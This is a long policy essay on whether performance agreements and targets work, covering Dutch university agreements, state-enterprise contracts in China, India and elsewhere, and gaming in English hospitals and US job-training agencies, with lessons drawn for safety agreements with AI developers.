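Seven universities of applied sciences failed on study success, but the committee judged one of them positively overall, leaving six to be penalised. The education minister, Jet Bussemaker, halved their penalty. Her letter to parliament, *Hoger Onderwijs-, Onderzoek- en Wetenschapsbeleid* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2016), put the total at about €7 million, which she would deduct in 2017 and share among the universities of applied sciences that had passed. That is about 4% of what the sector received each year under the agreements. The invented college would have lost about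 €333,000, less than 1% of its grant.

Bussemaker had reasons to be lenient. While the agreements were running, the accreditation agency demanded higher standards of the universities of applied sciences. These institutions also admit many students from vocational schools and, in the big cities, many from migrant families. They could have protected their completion rates by passing weaker work or admitting students more selectively, but many chose to maintain standards and access, and the minister said she understood. Completion at the large institutions in the western cities fell from 63% to 55%. At least one broad university of applied sciences met all three study success targets, so it was possible to meet them.

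The sector had warned of this conflict when it signed in 2012. The ministry knew of it but set the penalty anyway, then applied half the penalty to a ninth of the institutions. Some members of parliament still thought this was too much, and in February 2017 Grashoff (2017) moved that the government cancel the €7 million cut, arguing that quality mattered more than completion rates. The Evaluatiecommissie still recorded the cut as applied in its report the following month. Participants at the January meeting said that institutions were relieved in 2016 because they had avoided cuts, rather than because they had reached the Veerman committee's goals.

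### Why nobody can say how much the agreements achieved

The fullest account in English of the Dutch performance agreements comes from Jongbloed, Kaiser and Westerheijden, who helped to run the scheme. *Monitoring the Performance Agreements of Dutch higher education institutions*, a page from CHEPS, their research centre at the University of Twente, lists all three as members of the secretariat that prepared the review committee's decisions and reports, with funding from the ministry. They are open about having collected the data for the committee, and their conclusions are cautious.

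The larger problem is that every institution signed at the same time, leaving no comparison group. If some research universities had gone without an agreement and their completion rate had still risen from 60% to 70%, about four of the 14 points could be credited to the agreements; if it had stayed at 60%, all 14 could be. The review committee's *Prestatieafspraken* (Reviewcommissie Hoger Onderwijs en Onderzoek, 2017) accepts that a field experiment without a control group cannot prove cause and effect.

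Timing is one of two reasons to suspect that the agreements explain only part of the rise. A bachelor's degree takes three years at a research university and four at a university of applied sciences, and the indicator allows one more. The students counted in the 2015 completion rate had therefore started by 2011 at the research universities and by 2010 at the universities of applied sciences. The institutions signed in the autumn of 2012, when they could still help these students finish but had already recruited them, advised them and taught their first year.

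The other is money, because the ordinary funding formula already based some 20% of the teaching grant on degrees awarded. In 2011 the government had also strengthened the incentive for universities to graduate students within the standard time. Study success accounted for a third of the conditional budget, or less than 2% of the teaching grant. A research university therefore had about twelve times as much money depending on degrees under the formula as on study success under its agreement.

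The Evaluatiecommissie, chaired by Wim van de Donk, concluded that the precise effect of the agreements could hardly be determined, but that there seemed to be a correlation between the funding system and the results. Since every institution had the same system, the correlation can only mean that the agreements and the improvements came at the same time.

Its interviews provide better evidence that the agreements changed behaviour, although nobody can quantify the changes. People inside the institutions said that the agreements had put completion, teaching quality and length of study on managers' agendas and sped up work on them. In some places managers used the agreement to force through a policy that they had been unable to introduce before. Universities also improved their records, which made it easier to compare institutions.

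### The complaints

Van de Donk's committee supported some link between funding and performance, but it also thought the scheme had pushed institutions towards ticking boxes. In Erasmus Magazine's *Long-awaited advice*, van de Donk gives the example of accounting students whom firms hire before they finish their final year. Because they are already working, they take longer over their theses, which counts against the university's completion rate.

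*Kwaliteit door Dialoog* (Commissie prestatieafspraken hbo, 2017), a review commissioned by the universities of applied sciences, also reports that institutions set aside extra money meant for teaching in case the ministry cut their grants. A €7 million sanction therefore kept an unknown additional sum out of classrooms for several years. The review warns that whatever the indicators left out risked getting less attention, a common form of gaming.

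In the 2011 agreements, the government had also promised institutions that it would change laws and rules to make the targets easier to reach, including the rules on moving from vocational school to a university of applied sciences. Several of the changes came late, and Bussemaker had to ask the review committee how to allow for this in the final judgment. An authority that has broken its side of an agreement is badly placed to punish the other party, and the committee gave the delays as one reason for its leniency.

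Research universities called the agreements a success but refused to sign new ones. Karl Dittrich, president of their association, said that the government had drawn up the agreements too hastily and that staff had never accepted them. Sibrand Poppema, president of the University of Groningen, promised in UKrant to resist new ones "to our utmost capability". By then students had occupied a University of Amsterdam building, partly in protest at what they called efficiency thinking.

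### The quality agreements of 2019 to 2024

The next round grew out of a change in student finance. In 2015 the government had replaced student grants with loans and promised to spend the savings on better teaching. Each university was to work with its students and staff to write a plan for spending its share. The round had no compulsory national indicators, and the accreditation agency, NVAO, assessed the plans in place of van Vught's committee.

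The government also moved the financial sanction from the end of the process to near the start. The coalition that took office in 2017 had intended to cut funding for institutions that missed their goals. But under the deal that the minister signed with the universities and student unions in April 2018, the final evaluation carried no financial consequences. Institutions received the money for 2019 and 2020 with their regular grant, but the money for later years depended on the minister's approval of their plans.

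Between the two rounds, doubts about how far the universities had kept a spending promise made officials stricter than the universities expected. The universities had promised to invest some of their own money in teaching before the new funds arrived, but in January 2018 the National Audit Office reported that it was unclear how far they had done so. Parliament later attributed this to a lack of clear, quantifiable commitments, which had left the auditors with nothing to check, and asked for measurable plans.

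AEF and ResearchNed's *A learning process under pressure* (2021), a study that NVAO commissioned from the two research agencies, reports that NVAO's panels rejected 18 of 54 plans in the first round, when NVAO had expected only a few to fail. The main reason in every case was that the plan was too vague, because it lacked specific actions or budgets or covered only the first year or so. The institutions could try again, and by February 2021 the panels had approved every resubmitted plan they had reported on. The minister also approved two plans that NVAO had advised against.

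Six of the 54 institutions lost a little money after four years under the performance agreements. Under the quality agreements, the panels rejected the first plans of 18 of the 54, which put their funding for the later years in doubt until they wrote more precise ones. Dutch officials found it easier to withhold approval from a plan than to punish a disappointing result. Rejection hurt less because an institution could reverse it by rewriting its plan, but it did nothing to ensure that the institution would carry out the plan. AEF and ResearchNed looked only at the planning stage, so their findings don't show whether teaching improved.

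### Austria, Finland and Ontario

*Statlig finansiering av universitet och högskolor i Nederländerna, Norge och Österrike* (Melin, Berglund and colleagues, 2018), written for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, compares university funding in the Netherlands, Norway and Austria. Performance agreements govern about 92% of universities' core grant in Austria and 7% in the Netherlands. Austria's agreements last three years, and the ministry meets each university's leaders to discuss any departures from the agreement.

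Austrian universities don't feel thirteen times the pressure, because a ministry can't withhold 92% of the grant from a university that is still teaching thousands of students, and the university knows it. Melin and colleagues conclude that in practice the universities largely steer their own funding, within limits that the ministry sets. An Austrian agreement works more like a negotiated budget than like funding that depends on results.

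Finland also links its agreements to part of the core grant, while Denmark and Germany have used them alongside the funding formula to set direction. Jongbloed and colleagues found that many countries pay universities by performance without having evaluated whether it works.

Ontario announced the boldest plan in 2019, when the Canadian province said its strategic mandate agreements with universities and colleges would eventually tie 60% of their operating grants to performance. It postponed the link between results and money when the pandemic arrived, and had good reason to, since the pandemic would have distorted every indicator. But when it restarted the scheme, Ontario, like other governments, tied a much smaller share of funding to performance than it had threatened.

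### Formula funding in the United States

Comparison groups are easier to find in the United States, because some states pay public colleges partly by results and others don't. The states that do mostly use formulas, so a college has no individual target to negotiate. Researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in results in a state that adopted a formula with the change over the same years in states that did not. If completion rises by five points in both places, the estimated effect of the formula is zero.

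*Evaluating the Impacts of "New" Performance Funding in Higher Education* (Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar, 2015) compares Washington State's community colleges with colleges in other states. Jongbloed and colleagues cite it as evidence that formula funding has failed to raise completions. In 2007 Washington began to reward its community colleges when students reached milestones, such as earning their first credits or finishing a qualification. Compared with the colleges in other states, Washington's did not keep more of their students or award more two-year associate degrees, but they did award more short certificates, which take less than a year. A short certificate may help someone get a job, but the state had mainly hoped that more students would stay on and finish degrees.

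Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues reviewed the American research in *Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* (2020). They found that performance funding had either no effect or modestly positive effects on retention and graduation. They found more convincing evidence that colleges restricted access and gamed the formulas, and the harm tended to fall on disadvantaged students and on institutions with less money. In a 2017 study, for example, Umbricht, Fernandez and Ortagus found that Indiana's public universities became more selective after the state adopted performance funding but did not produce more graduates.

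Universities have an incentive to turn away weaker applicants, because doing so can raise completion rates without any improvement in teaching. Most Dutch universities of applied sciences could not do this, since Dutch higher education is largely open to anyone with the right school diploma. The exception was the arts colleges, which choose students by audition or portfolio. They were also the only group of universities of applied sciences that raised completion and cut dropout substantially. They selected students before the agreements too, so this doesn't prove that they gamed the agreements, but it suggests that the results depended heavily on which students were admitted.

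The American evidence is stronger on cause and effect than the Dutch, but it concerns formulas that pay out automatically. Van Vught's committee could accept that a university had kept admitting students from poor families as a reason to excuse a bad figure. That discretion probably reduced the pressure to turn such students away, but it also meant that few institutions were penalised for missing a target.

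### The advantage of paying the bills

Governments held a strong position in all of these cases. State grants make up about 60% of university income in the Netherlands and Norway and almost 80% in Austria, according to Melin and colleagues. Bussemaker collected €7 million by paying six institutions less the following year, so she did not have to go to court. Universities can't easily move abroad, and they mostly shared the ministry's goal of having more students graduate. The ministry could also check many of their figures against national databases.

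A government has no such grant to cut when it deals with a frontier AI developer, and no national register of how safe the company's models are. If small penalties had no clearly measurable effect on institutions that depended on the state, they are unlikely to change how independent companies behave by much.

None of these governments imposed a large penalty under a negotiated agreement, so the university cases cannot show whether one would work. They are more useful for deciding what developers should promise. Dutch institutions were most reliable on things their managers could order, such as contact hours and staff training. An AI developer's managers can likewise order an outside test or the publication of its results, and an inspector can check whether they did. The managers have less control over how a model behaves once millions of people use it, just as a university has limited control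 over whether its students finish.

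## Did contracts with state enterprises improve performance?

Most contracts between governments and state enterprises had no clear effect on the enterprises' performance. In China, which signed far more of these contracts than any other country, the average contract may have lowered productivity. A minority did raise productivity, and two World Bank economists studied what those contracts had in common.

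State enterprises resemble AI developers more than universities do, because they sell products and their managers know far more about the technology they use than any official. But unlike AI developers, they belong to the government.

### How a manager who can reach 100 promises 80

Economists call the relationship between a government and the managers of its enterprises a principal-agent problem. The government (the principal) wants a result that depends on the manager's (the agent's) effort. It sees the result but can't tell how much of it came from effort and how much from luck or old equipment. Shirley and Xu (1998), in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment*, argue that three problems can lead the manager to shirk under a contract: the manager knows more than the government, the rewards and penalties are too weak, or the government doesn't keep its promises.

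The manager of a hypothetical state electricity company knows that it could reach a productivity score of 100 next year, but only by confronting the union about overtime and dropping a supplier who is friendly with a minister. If the manager avoids both fights, the company will score 80. The manager would take on both fights for $10,000.

The ministry thinks the highest score the company can reach is somewhere between 75 and 105. The manager offers 80 and blames the generators. The official gets every figure from the company and can't prove otherwise, so they sign at 80. A year later the company scores 80 and the manager has met the target, but the company could have scored 100, and the public loses the difference. If another company with the same generators had scored 98, the official would have known to ask for more. An AI developer could negotiate in the same way over the share of attacks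 its safeguards must block, because only its own staff know how many they could block with more work.

Suppose the ministry suspects the target is soft and adds a bonus of $200 for every point above 80. A score of 100 would earn the manager $4,000 for $10,000 worth of trouble, so the company still scores 80. At $600 a point the bonus would be $12,000, and the manager would aim for 100. Governments rarely offer that much. A successful manager might earn more than a minister, and an official who can't tell effort from luck may fear paying $12,000 for a score that came from good rain at the hydroelectric dams.

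Suppose the ministry offers the $12,000, but previous governments often failed to pay such bonuses. A manager who sees an even chance of payment will value the offer at $6,000 and leave the company at 80. The manager would aim higher only if the chance of payment were better than five in six. The ministry may also have promised to make the army and the hospitals pay their electricity bills. If they don't pay, the company can't get past 85 however hard the manager works. A manager who expects the ministry to let the bills go unpaid has a good reason to insist on a target of 80, because the manager would be blamed for missing 100. The manager may also fear that a score of 100 would become next year's minimum, which economists call the ratchet effect.

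### Twelve monopolies in six countries

Shirley and Xu looked at 12 contracts with state monopolies in Ghana, India, South Korea, Mexico, the Philippines and Senegal. The companies supplied water, electricity, telephone services, oil or gas. For each one the researchers compared trends before and after the contract in three measures:

- return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what the company owns
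- labour productivity, or output per worker
- total factor productivity, which compares output with everything the company used to produce it, including workers, machines and fuel.

They compared trends because, if a company was improving by 3% a year before its contract and continued at the same rate afterwards, the contract made no difference.

According to Shirley, total factor productivity grew faster or reversed a decline at only three of the 12 companies: Ghana's water company, Mexico's electricity company and Senegal's telephone company. Six continued as before and three did substantially worse. The trend in return on assets worsened at three companies and barely changed at the rest, and the trend in output per worker changed at only two.

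The researchers did not choose the 12 companies at random and had no similar companies without contracts to compare them with. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in so small a group. But if contracts had been very effective, more than three of the 12 companies would probably have shown a benefit.

The results first appeared in *Bureaucrats in Business*, a 1995 World Bank report that argued for less state ownership. Fine and Bayliss criticise the report for ignoring other ways to reform the public sector. They also cite two economists who reanalysed its data and found no evidence that countries with large state sectors performed worse than average. These objections mainly weaken the Bank's case for privatisation, but they are also a reason to examine the contracts one by one.

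*Why Performance Contracts for State-Owned Enterprises Haven't Worked*, a 1998 note by Shirley, reports that every company scored under its contract was rated at least satisfactory, including those whose productivity was falling. India's National Thermal Power Corporation earned 30% of its score from the amount of electricity it generated. It hit that target and officials rated it excellent, but its inputs had grown three times as fast as its output, and its total factor productivity was lower than before the contract.

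Managers had several ways to get targets like these. South Korea's telephone company had about 40, too many for an official to follow closely. Ghana's water company changed more than a third of its targets every year, which made it hard to compare one year with the next. In India, negotiations sometimes took so long that the parties set the targets at what the company had already achieved. The officials negotiating with the managers earned less, had lower status, and often had their responsibilities changed partway through.

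The rewards were weak too. Five of the 12 contracts offered cash bonuses, but these depended on the flawed targets. In 1998, Shirley counted only two contracts that had led to a bonus or a punishment for poor results.

Senegal's electricity company, SENELEC, had all three problems. Its contract contained 22 criteria but no reward for meeting them, and the officials in charge had no reliable way to impose a penalty. The government promised to make other state companies pay their electricity bills but often failed to. SENELEC's productivity declined. The governments of Ghana and India broke the same promise to their own electricity companies. None of the 12 companies could take its government to court.

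Shirley says that the contracts gave productivity two-thirds of the weight on average. This counts against the objection that these governments cared more about jobs than efficiency, so that the contracts worked in a way the researchers didn't measure. Most social duties also cost a company about the same every year, so they shouldn't have changed the trend.

Shirley suggests two reasons why governments signed contracts they would not enforce. Some wanted to meet the conditions of a World Bank loan, and others had not realised how politically damaging enforcement would be. It would have meant dismissing loyal managers, letting companies lay off workers, and finding money for unpaid bills. Selling the companies would hardly have been more painful, so Shirley expects contracts to fail in countries that lack the political will to privatise.

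### Contracts with private managers

Governments did better when they hired private firms to run state companies. Shirley examined 20 such contracts in 11 countries and found that profitability and productivity both improved in 13. Only two failed on both measures.

How contractors were paid made a difference at two Kenyan sugar companies. At Nzoia Sugar, the contractor received a large fixed fee and earned a good return whatever happened, and performance did not improve. The contract at Mumias Sugar, which succeeded, had a fixed fee that covered only the contractor's costs, so the contractor made money only once the company was profitable.

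Competition may explain much of the gap between private and public managers. Ten of the 13 successes were in competitive markets such as hotels and farming, whereas all 12 of the companies with public managers were monopolies. Shirley adds that information is easier to get in industries where technology changes slowly and everyone can judge the product, such as sugar or water. Frontier AI developers do compete, so an official can compare one company's test results with another's, but the technology changes within months and there is no agreed measure of safety.

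Shirley's comparison of two privatised telephone monopolies shows what government commitment can look like. Chile passed laws that set out each step of a dispute, ending with an appeal to an independent Supreme Court. Its network's growth rate almost doubled, to 14.3% a year. The Philippines had no clear non-political way to settle disputes, and its regulator had few limits when setting prices. Its network grew more slowly after the reforms than before them. The two countries also differed in other ways, including how much competition they allowed, so the difference in growth can't be attributed entirely to the courts.

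Shirley also warns that private owners have stronger reasons than public managers to exploit a government whose negotiators are weak. The warning also applies to AI developers, who can afford very good negotiators.

### China's hundred thousand contracts

Many of China's contracts were with ordinary factories that had competitors. Shirley and Xu used a survey of 769 state manufacturers in four provinces. The 2000 version of their study, reprinted by the Institute of Public Enterprises, covers 503 companies with contracts and 63 without from 1980 to 1989.

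They compared each company's output per worker with its own earlier record, adjusting for its equipment, conditions in its industry, and other reforms of the same years, such as letting managers decide what to produce. Companies with contracts were 0.5% less productive, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

But the comparison could be misleading if companies tended to sign when they were already doing well. Shirley and Xu therefore estimated how likely a company was to have a contract from the share of other companies in its province that had one. Local officials largely decided that share, so it should have little to do with how well any one factory was doing. With this correction, they estimated that contracts lowered productivity by about 17.5%. This estimate is less certain than the first because it assumes that provinces that favored contracts did not differ in other ways that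 affected factories. Contracts also spread so fast, from 8% of the companies in 1986 to 88% in 1989, that few companies without one remained for comparison by the end. Most companies that signed had only two or three years under contract.

The contracts varied, so the researchers could examine each feature separately. The table shows their estimates for a typical company in the 2000 version. Each figure is the difference in productivity between contracts with the feature and otherwise similar contracts without it.

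| Feature of the contract | Problem it should ease | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Main target is profit, rather than output or tax | Information | About 6% higher |
| Existing manager won the job by bidding | Information | About 13% lower |
| Workers' pay tied more closely to profit | Incentives | About 6% higher |
| Each extra year of contract length | Commitment | About 2% higher |
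| Manager posted a bond, lost if the target is missed | Commitment | No measurable difference |

The pay figure compares, for example, a contract whose wage bill would rise by 6% when profit rose by 10% with one whose wage bill would rise by 3%. Bidding should have helped, because rival candidates' offers reveal what they think a company can do, but existing managers won 83 of the 94 auctions, which suggests that few were really open.

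A contract with all the bad features, in an industry with little competition, was associated with productivity about 28% lower than having no contract. One with all the good features, in a competitive industry, was associated with productivity about 15% higher. Shirley and Xu estimated that 38% of the companies gained an average of 6.5% and the other 62% lost an average of 10.3%, so the average company lost about 4%.

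The study went through three versions, whose results differ on some points. In the earliest, *The empirical effects of performance contracts* (1998), Shirley and Xu calculated that a contract with every good feature could raise a company's productivity growth rate by as much as 10%. Only 2.2% of companies had such a contract, according to Shirley's note of the same year. Contracts did more harm where incentives were weak and where managers kept their information advantage. In the final version, *Empirical Effects of Performance Contracts* (2001), Shirley and Xu found that slightly more than half of the companies gained, but bad contracts did so much damage that the average effect was still no better than zero. In all three versions, contracts brought no average gain and their design mattered a great deal.

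The studies differ most on government commitment. In 1998 Shirley and Xu found no link between their measures of commitment and the results, which counts against that part of their model. In the 2000 results, longer contracts seemed to help but bonds did not, and in the 2001 results both were associated with success. Neither feature shows whether a ministry kept its promises. A long contract is at most a sign that it intends to, and a bond puts the manager's money at risk, not the government's. The Chinese data therefore can't settle whether broken promises ruin contracts. The best evidence that they do is still the unpaid electricity bills in Ghana, India and Senegal, which are only a few cases.

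Most Chinese contracts were poor even though the central government made contracting national policy. It left the details to local governments, which tended to adopt a bare minimum, according to an observer Shirley and Xu cite. Officials may have written contracts to suit their own political interests, or weakened the incentives because they wanted profits, jobs and investment at once and feared that managers would pursue one at the expense of the others. Shirley and Xu find these explanations more plausible than ignorance of good design, which seems unlikely.

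### Better results, and what produced them

In an earlier World Bank study, Nellis judged the contracts more favorably. He found no dramatic improvement in company finances, but he did find clearer goals, better accounts and audits, and more discussion between managers and ministries. The negotiations probably helped more than the contracts themselves. Contracts worked best in companies that already ran on commercial lines, had decent managers and kept sound records, and they could not rescue a failing company. Nellis concluded that promoters had oversold the contracts. MyJoyOnline later reported a similar complaint from a Ghanaian finance minister, who said that only three of the 28 state companies with contracts had paid a dividend every year over four years. Some of the others existed to provide social services, so dividends are a harsh test for them.

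The modest benefits Nellis describes may be worth having for AI. An agreement that only required a developer to keep proper records of its safety tests, in a form officials could read, would reduce the information problem before the next negotiation.

India provides the most favourable long-run evidence. Since the late 1980s, its government has signed yearly contracts, called memoranda of understanding, with state enterprises. Gunasekar and Sarkar (2014) followed 214 of these companies over 30 years, 133 of which signed and 81 of which never did, and found that signing raised return on assets. The result held even though some of the companies had also sold shares to private investors, which earlier researchers had credited for the improvement.

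Gunasekar and Sarkar attribute the gain to the freedom a company got when it signed and met its targets. It had more say over investment, joint ventures and staff, and ministers interfered less in its daily business. If they are right, the targets may have mattered little, and the official ratings are consistent with that. From 2004 to 2013 evaluators issued about 1,200 ratings, and nine were "poor", the only grade that ruled out performance-related pay altogether. But an Indian government plan called the system "ineffective and dysfunctional" because the extra freedom was mostly marginal. Even if the freedom did help, a government can't offer it to an AI developer, which already decides what to invest in and whom to hire.

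Closer supervision also improved the performance of Chinese state companies, years after the government had given up on contracts. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Does External Monitoring from the Government Improve the Performance of State-Owned Enterprises?*, studied SASAC, a commission China created in 2003 to act as the legal owner of its state companies. SASAC appointed supervisors to the companies and judged their top executives more accurately. Over the full study period, 1998 to 2007, state companies were on average about 20% less productive than similar private ones and paid 6.4% more for materials, even though their connections should have got them discounts. Li and Zhang suspect kickbacks and careless purchasing.

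The difference-in-differences analysis used private companies, which SASAC did not supervise, as the comparison group. After SASAC was set up in 2003, state companies' productivity rose by 12.6% relative to private companies, and the prices they paid for materials fell by 3.9%. These changes closed about half of each gap as measured before 2003, when the gaps were wider than their averages for the whole period. Geographic evidence supports the idea that supervision was the cause. State companies performed worse if they were far from the office that oversaw them or separated from it by rough terrain, and SASAC reduced this disadvantage.

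SASAC's supervisors acted for the owner and could compare what a factory paid for steel with the market price, advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Still, the result suggests that a government that lacks information may gain more by putting people inside a company than by bargaining harder over a target.

### Ministries and agencies

Kenya has taken performance contracts furthest inside government. In the financial year 2020/21, the system's 17th annual round, 354 public bodies had contracts, including 21 ministries, 232 state corporations and 98 colleges and universities (Government of Kenya, 2022). The *Performance Contracting Guidelines* for 2025/26 require every body to use the same model contract and forbid changes to its structure. A central unit vets the contracts and evaluates the results each year. This should make it harder for a manager to overwhelm officials with dozens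 of special targets, though each body still helps choose its own indicators and negotiates the target levels.

There is little evidence that Kenya's performance contracts improved public services. Odongo and Wang (2017), in *Performance contracting and performance in the public sector of Kenya*, studied 141 senior managers and reported that departments that adopt the practices perform better. But senior managers have reason to speak well of a system the government uses to judge them. The system also now covers so many public bodies that there are few others to compare them with. Owalo (2024), a former cabinet minister, argues in *How performance contracting improves management in public institutions* that the contracts connect each body's plans with its budget and with results for citizens, but the article does not test the system.

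Rwanda's government agreed to a much stricter test, although it concerned teachers' pay rather than agreements with whole ministries. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment run with the government among primary school teachers. It used a "pay-for-percentile" scheme, which rewards teachers according to how their pupils rank against others who started at a similar level. There is no target to negotiate, so nobody can promise 80 while knowing that 100 is possible. A regulator could likewise give several developers' models the same safety test and rank the results, although a model could rank first even if all of them did poorly.

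## How targets get gamed, and whether safety targets would be

Gaming means improving an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure. Some American colleges did this when states paid them by results, and managers of state enterprises did something similar by negotiating soft targets. Economists have studied gaming especially closely in English hospitals and American job-training agencies, where managers found many ways to make their figures look better. But English hospitals also treated patients sooner, so evidence of gaming doesn't by itself show that a target failed.

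### Four ways to game a target

Suppose an ambulance service could reach 90% of emergencies within eight minutes, but its target is 75%. Each year the government pays £1,000 for every percentage point above the target, then makes that year's result the next year's target. A service that goes straight to 90% earns £15,000 in the first year and nothing afterwards. One that goes to 80%, then 85%, then 90% earns the same total over three years with less effort in the first two, but some patients wait longer than they needed to.

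This is the ratchet effect, which can also hold back managers of state enterprises. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled managers' choice as a trade-off between a reward now and a harder target later, and considered basing future targets on current performance almost universal in economic planning. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote a description of the Soviet version, in which a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". But managers may worry about this less than the theory implies. *The Ratchet Effect*, a *Management Science* study, used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after good results, but managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, particularly when they had more private information about future performance.

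A single target for everyone avoids the ratchet but creates what economists call a threshold effect, in which results crowd just inside the target. Suppose that no patient may wait more than 12 months. Hospital A treats 99 of its 100 patients within a month and the last one after 13 months, so it fails. Hospital B makes all 100 wait 11 months, and passes. Hospital A's managers have a reason to let ordinary waits lengthen while they deal with the last patient. Fitting each target to the organisation's own past results would reduce the crowding, but it would bring back the ratchet.

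Organisations can also neglect whatever the target leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this in 1991. In a simple version, an eye clinic sees two patients an hour for 40 hours a week, and divides its time equally between new patients and follow-up appointments because both matter. The health ministry then sets a target that counts only new patients. If the clinic moves ten hours a week from follow-ups to new patients, it sees 60 new patients instead of 40, which the ministry records as a 50% improvement, but only 20 follow-up patients instead of 40. A larger reward gives the clinic a reason to move more hours, so a weak reward may be better than a strong one where important work is hard to measure.

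The easiest way to game a target is to change the record. Suppose an ambulance service reaches 70 of 100 emergencies within eight minutes and another ten within nine. If a clerk changes six of those ten late times to eight minutes, the share reached on time rises from 70% to 76%, though no ambulance has arrived any sooner. Moving a bad result into next year's figures has a similar effect and may not break any rule.

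### Hospitals and ambulances in England

From 2001 the English health department gave each trust, or local health organisation, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating drew on about 50 kinds of target, but a few key ones, mostly about waiting times, counted most. In the first year 12 hospitals received no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar tax-funded health services but no star ratings, so researchers can compare them with England.

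The official figures improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland before and after the policy began. English waits fell by 13 days on average relative to Scottish ones, and by 55 days at the 90th percentile, the wait that one patient in ten exceeds. Planned admissions rose by 11%. Critics had expected hospitals to achieve this by neglecting other patients, but emergency admissions did not fall, and death rates within 30 days improved relative to Scotland on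 two of three measures and did not change significantly on the third. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by the same researchers, found that England did better than Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the gap differed.

Propper and colleagues did find that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could stop the clock by suspending a patient who was not ready for treatment, or it could remove the patient from the list. Propper and colleagues estimate that a hospital under heavy pressure from the target (at the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure (at the 10th), suspended about 70 more and removed about 180 more. They suspect that the suspensions and removals were mostly better management of the lists, or too few to affect patients' health overall.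 But they concede that their quality measures cover only patients whom a hospital treated, and that some of the removed patients may never have been treated.

Ambulances provide a cleaner test because the whole United Kingdom eventually adopted the same target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) counted how many of England's 31 or 32 ambulance trusts met each standard before the star ratings covered them and in the ratings' final year.

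| Standard | Role in the ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls: 75% within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| Life-threatening calls: 95% within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| Other emergency calls: 75% within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |
| Other emergency calls: 95% within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, changed in 2004–05 | 13 | 7 |

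Trusts improved greatly on the measures that counted most but not on the others. In Wales, which had the same eight-minute target but no star ratings, the ambulance service missed the target, and the government lowered the share of calls it had to reach in time to 65% and then 60%.

Some of the English gain was false, though nobody knows how much. Inspectors found that a third of the ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times, and at some the graph of response times had a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Trusts also defined life-threatening calls differently, so the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, where an ambulance can reach more people in eight minutes.

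Hospitals also found ways around their targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. Others met a requirement to find patients a bed by putting their trolleys in a hallway and calling the trolleys beds. Doctors reported that managers brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials were measuring performance. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

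Nobody regularly audited the figures. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Bevan and Hood call this lack of checking an "audit hole" and suspect that ministers, who also wanted good figures, had little reason to fill it.

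Hospitals could also move delays to a stage that the official waiting time did not include. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waiting times fell sharply in those years, but total waiting time did not, because patients with shorter official waits had spent longer having tests before they joined the list.

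### Job-training agencies in the United States

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, American agencies that trained disadvantaged people for work could earn extra money if enough of their trainees had jobs when the agencies reported on them. An agency could report a trainee at any time in the 90 days after training ended. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) includes a chapter by the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke on how agencies used those 90 days.

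The agencies' best strategy was to report trainees who had jobs right away, before they could lose them, and to wait on the others in case they found work. Courty and Marschke compared the results that agencies reported with what they would have reported on the last day of training. Choosing the date raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, though the trainees had learned nothing more.

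Agencies could gain again at the end of the year by choosing when to report jobless trainees. Suppose an agency needs a 60% employment rate and has reported 200 trainees, 130 of them with jobs. It has 30 more jobless trainees it hasn't yet reported. If it reports all 30, its rate falls to 56.5% and it loses the award. If it reports only 16, it stays just above 60% and can push the other 14 into next year's figures. If only 110 of the 200 had jobs, the agency would fail anyway, so it would gain by reporting all 30 now to keep them out of next year's figures. Courty and Marschke found that agencies did report jobless trainees sooner when they were doing either very well or very badly against their standard.

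Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that this gaming harmed the programme's real purpose and was not just bookkeeping. Trainees' earnings gains were smaller at agencies that timed their reports more aggressively. Gains were also smaller for people who trained in June, the last month of the reporting year, and agencies were more likely to cut their training short.

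*Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) reviewed the wider evidence and found that, in most studies, performance systems had encouraged agencies to pick the most employable applicants and manipulate results, and had not raised the average benefit of the training. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied a similar scheme that moved to paying providers entirely by results. They also found gaming, but it had little effect on outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to get more of the readily employable people into jobs, but the jobs didn't last any longer.

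### What a safety agreement could measure

English officials wanted shorter waits and could measure them, at least roughly. Safety can't be measured directly, so an official who wants safer AI would have to choose among five substitute measures, which differ in who holds the data and how easily a company could improve its results without making its AI safer.

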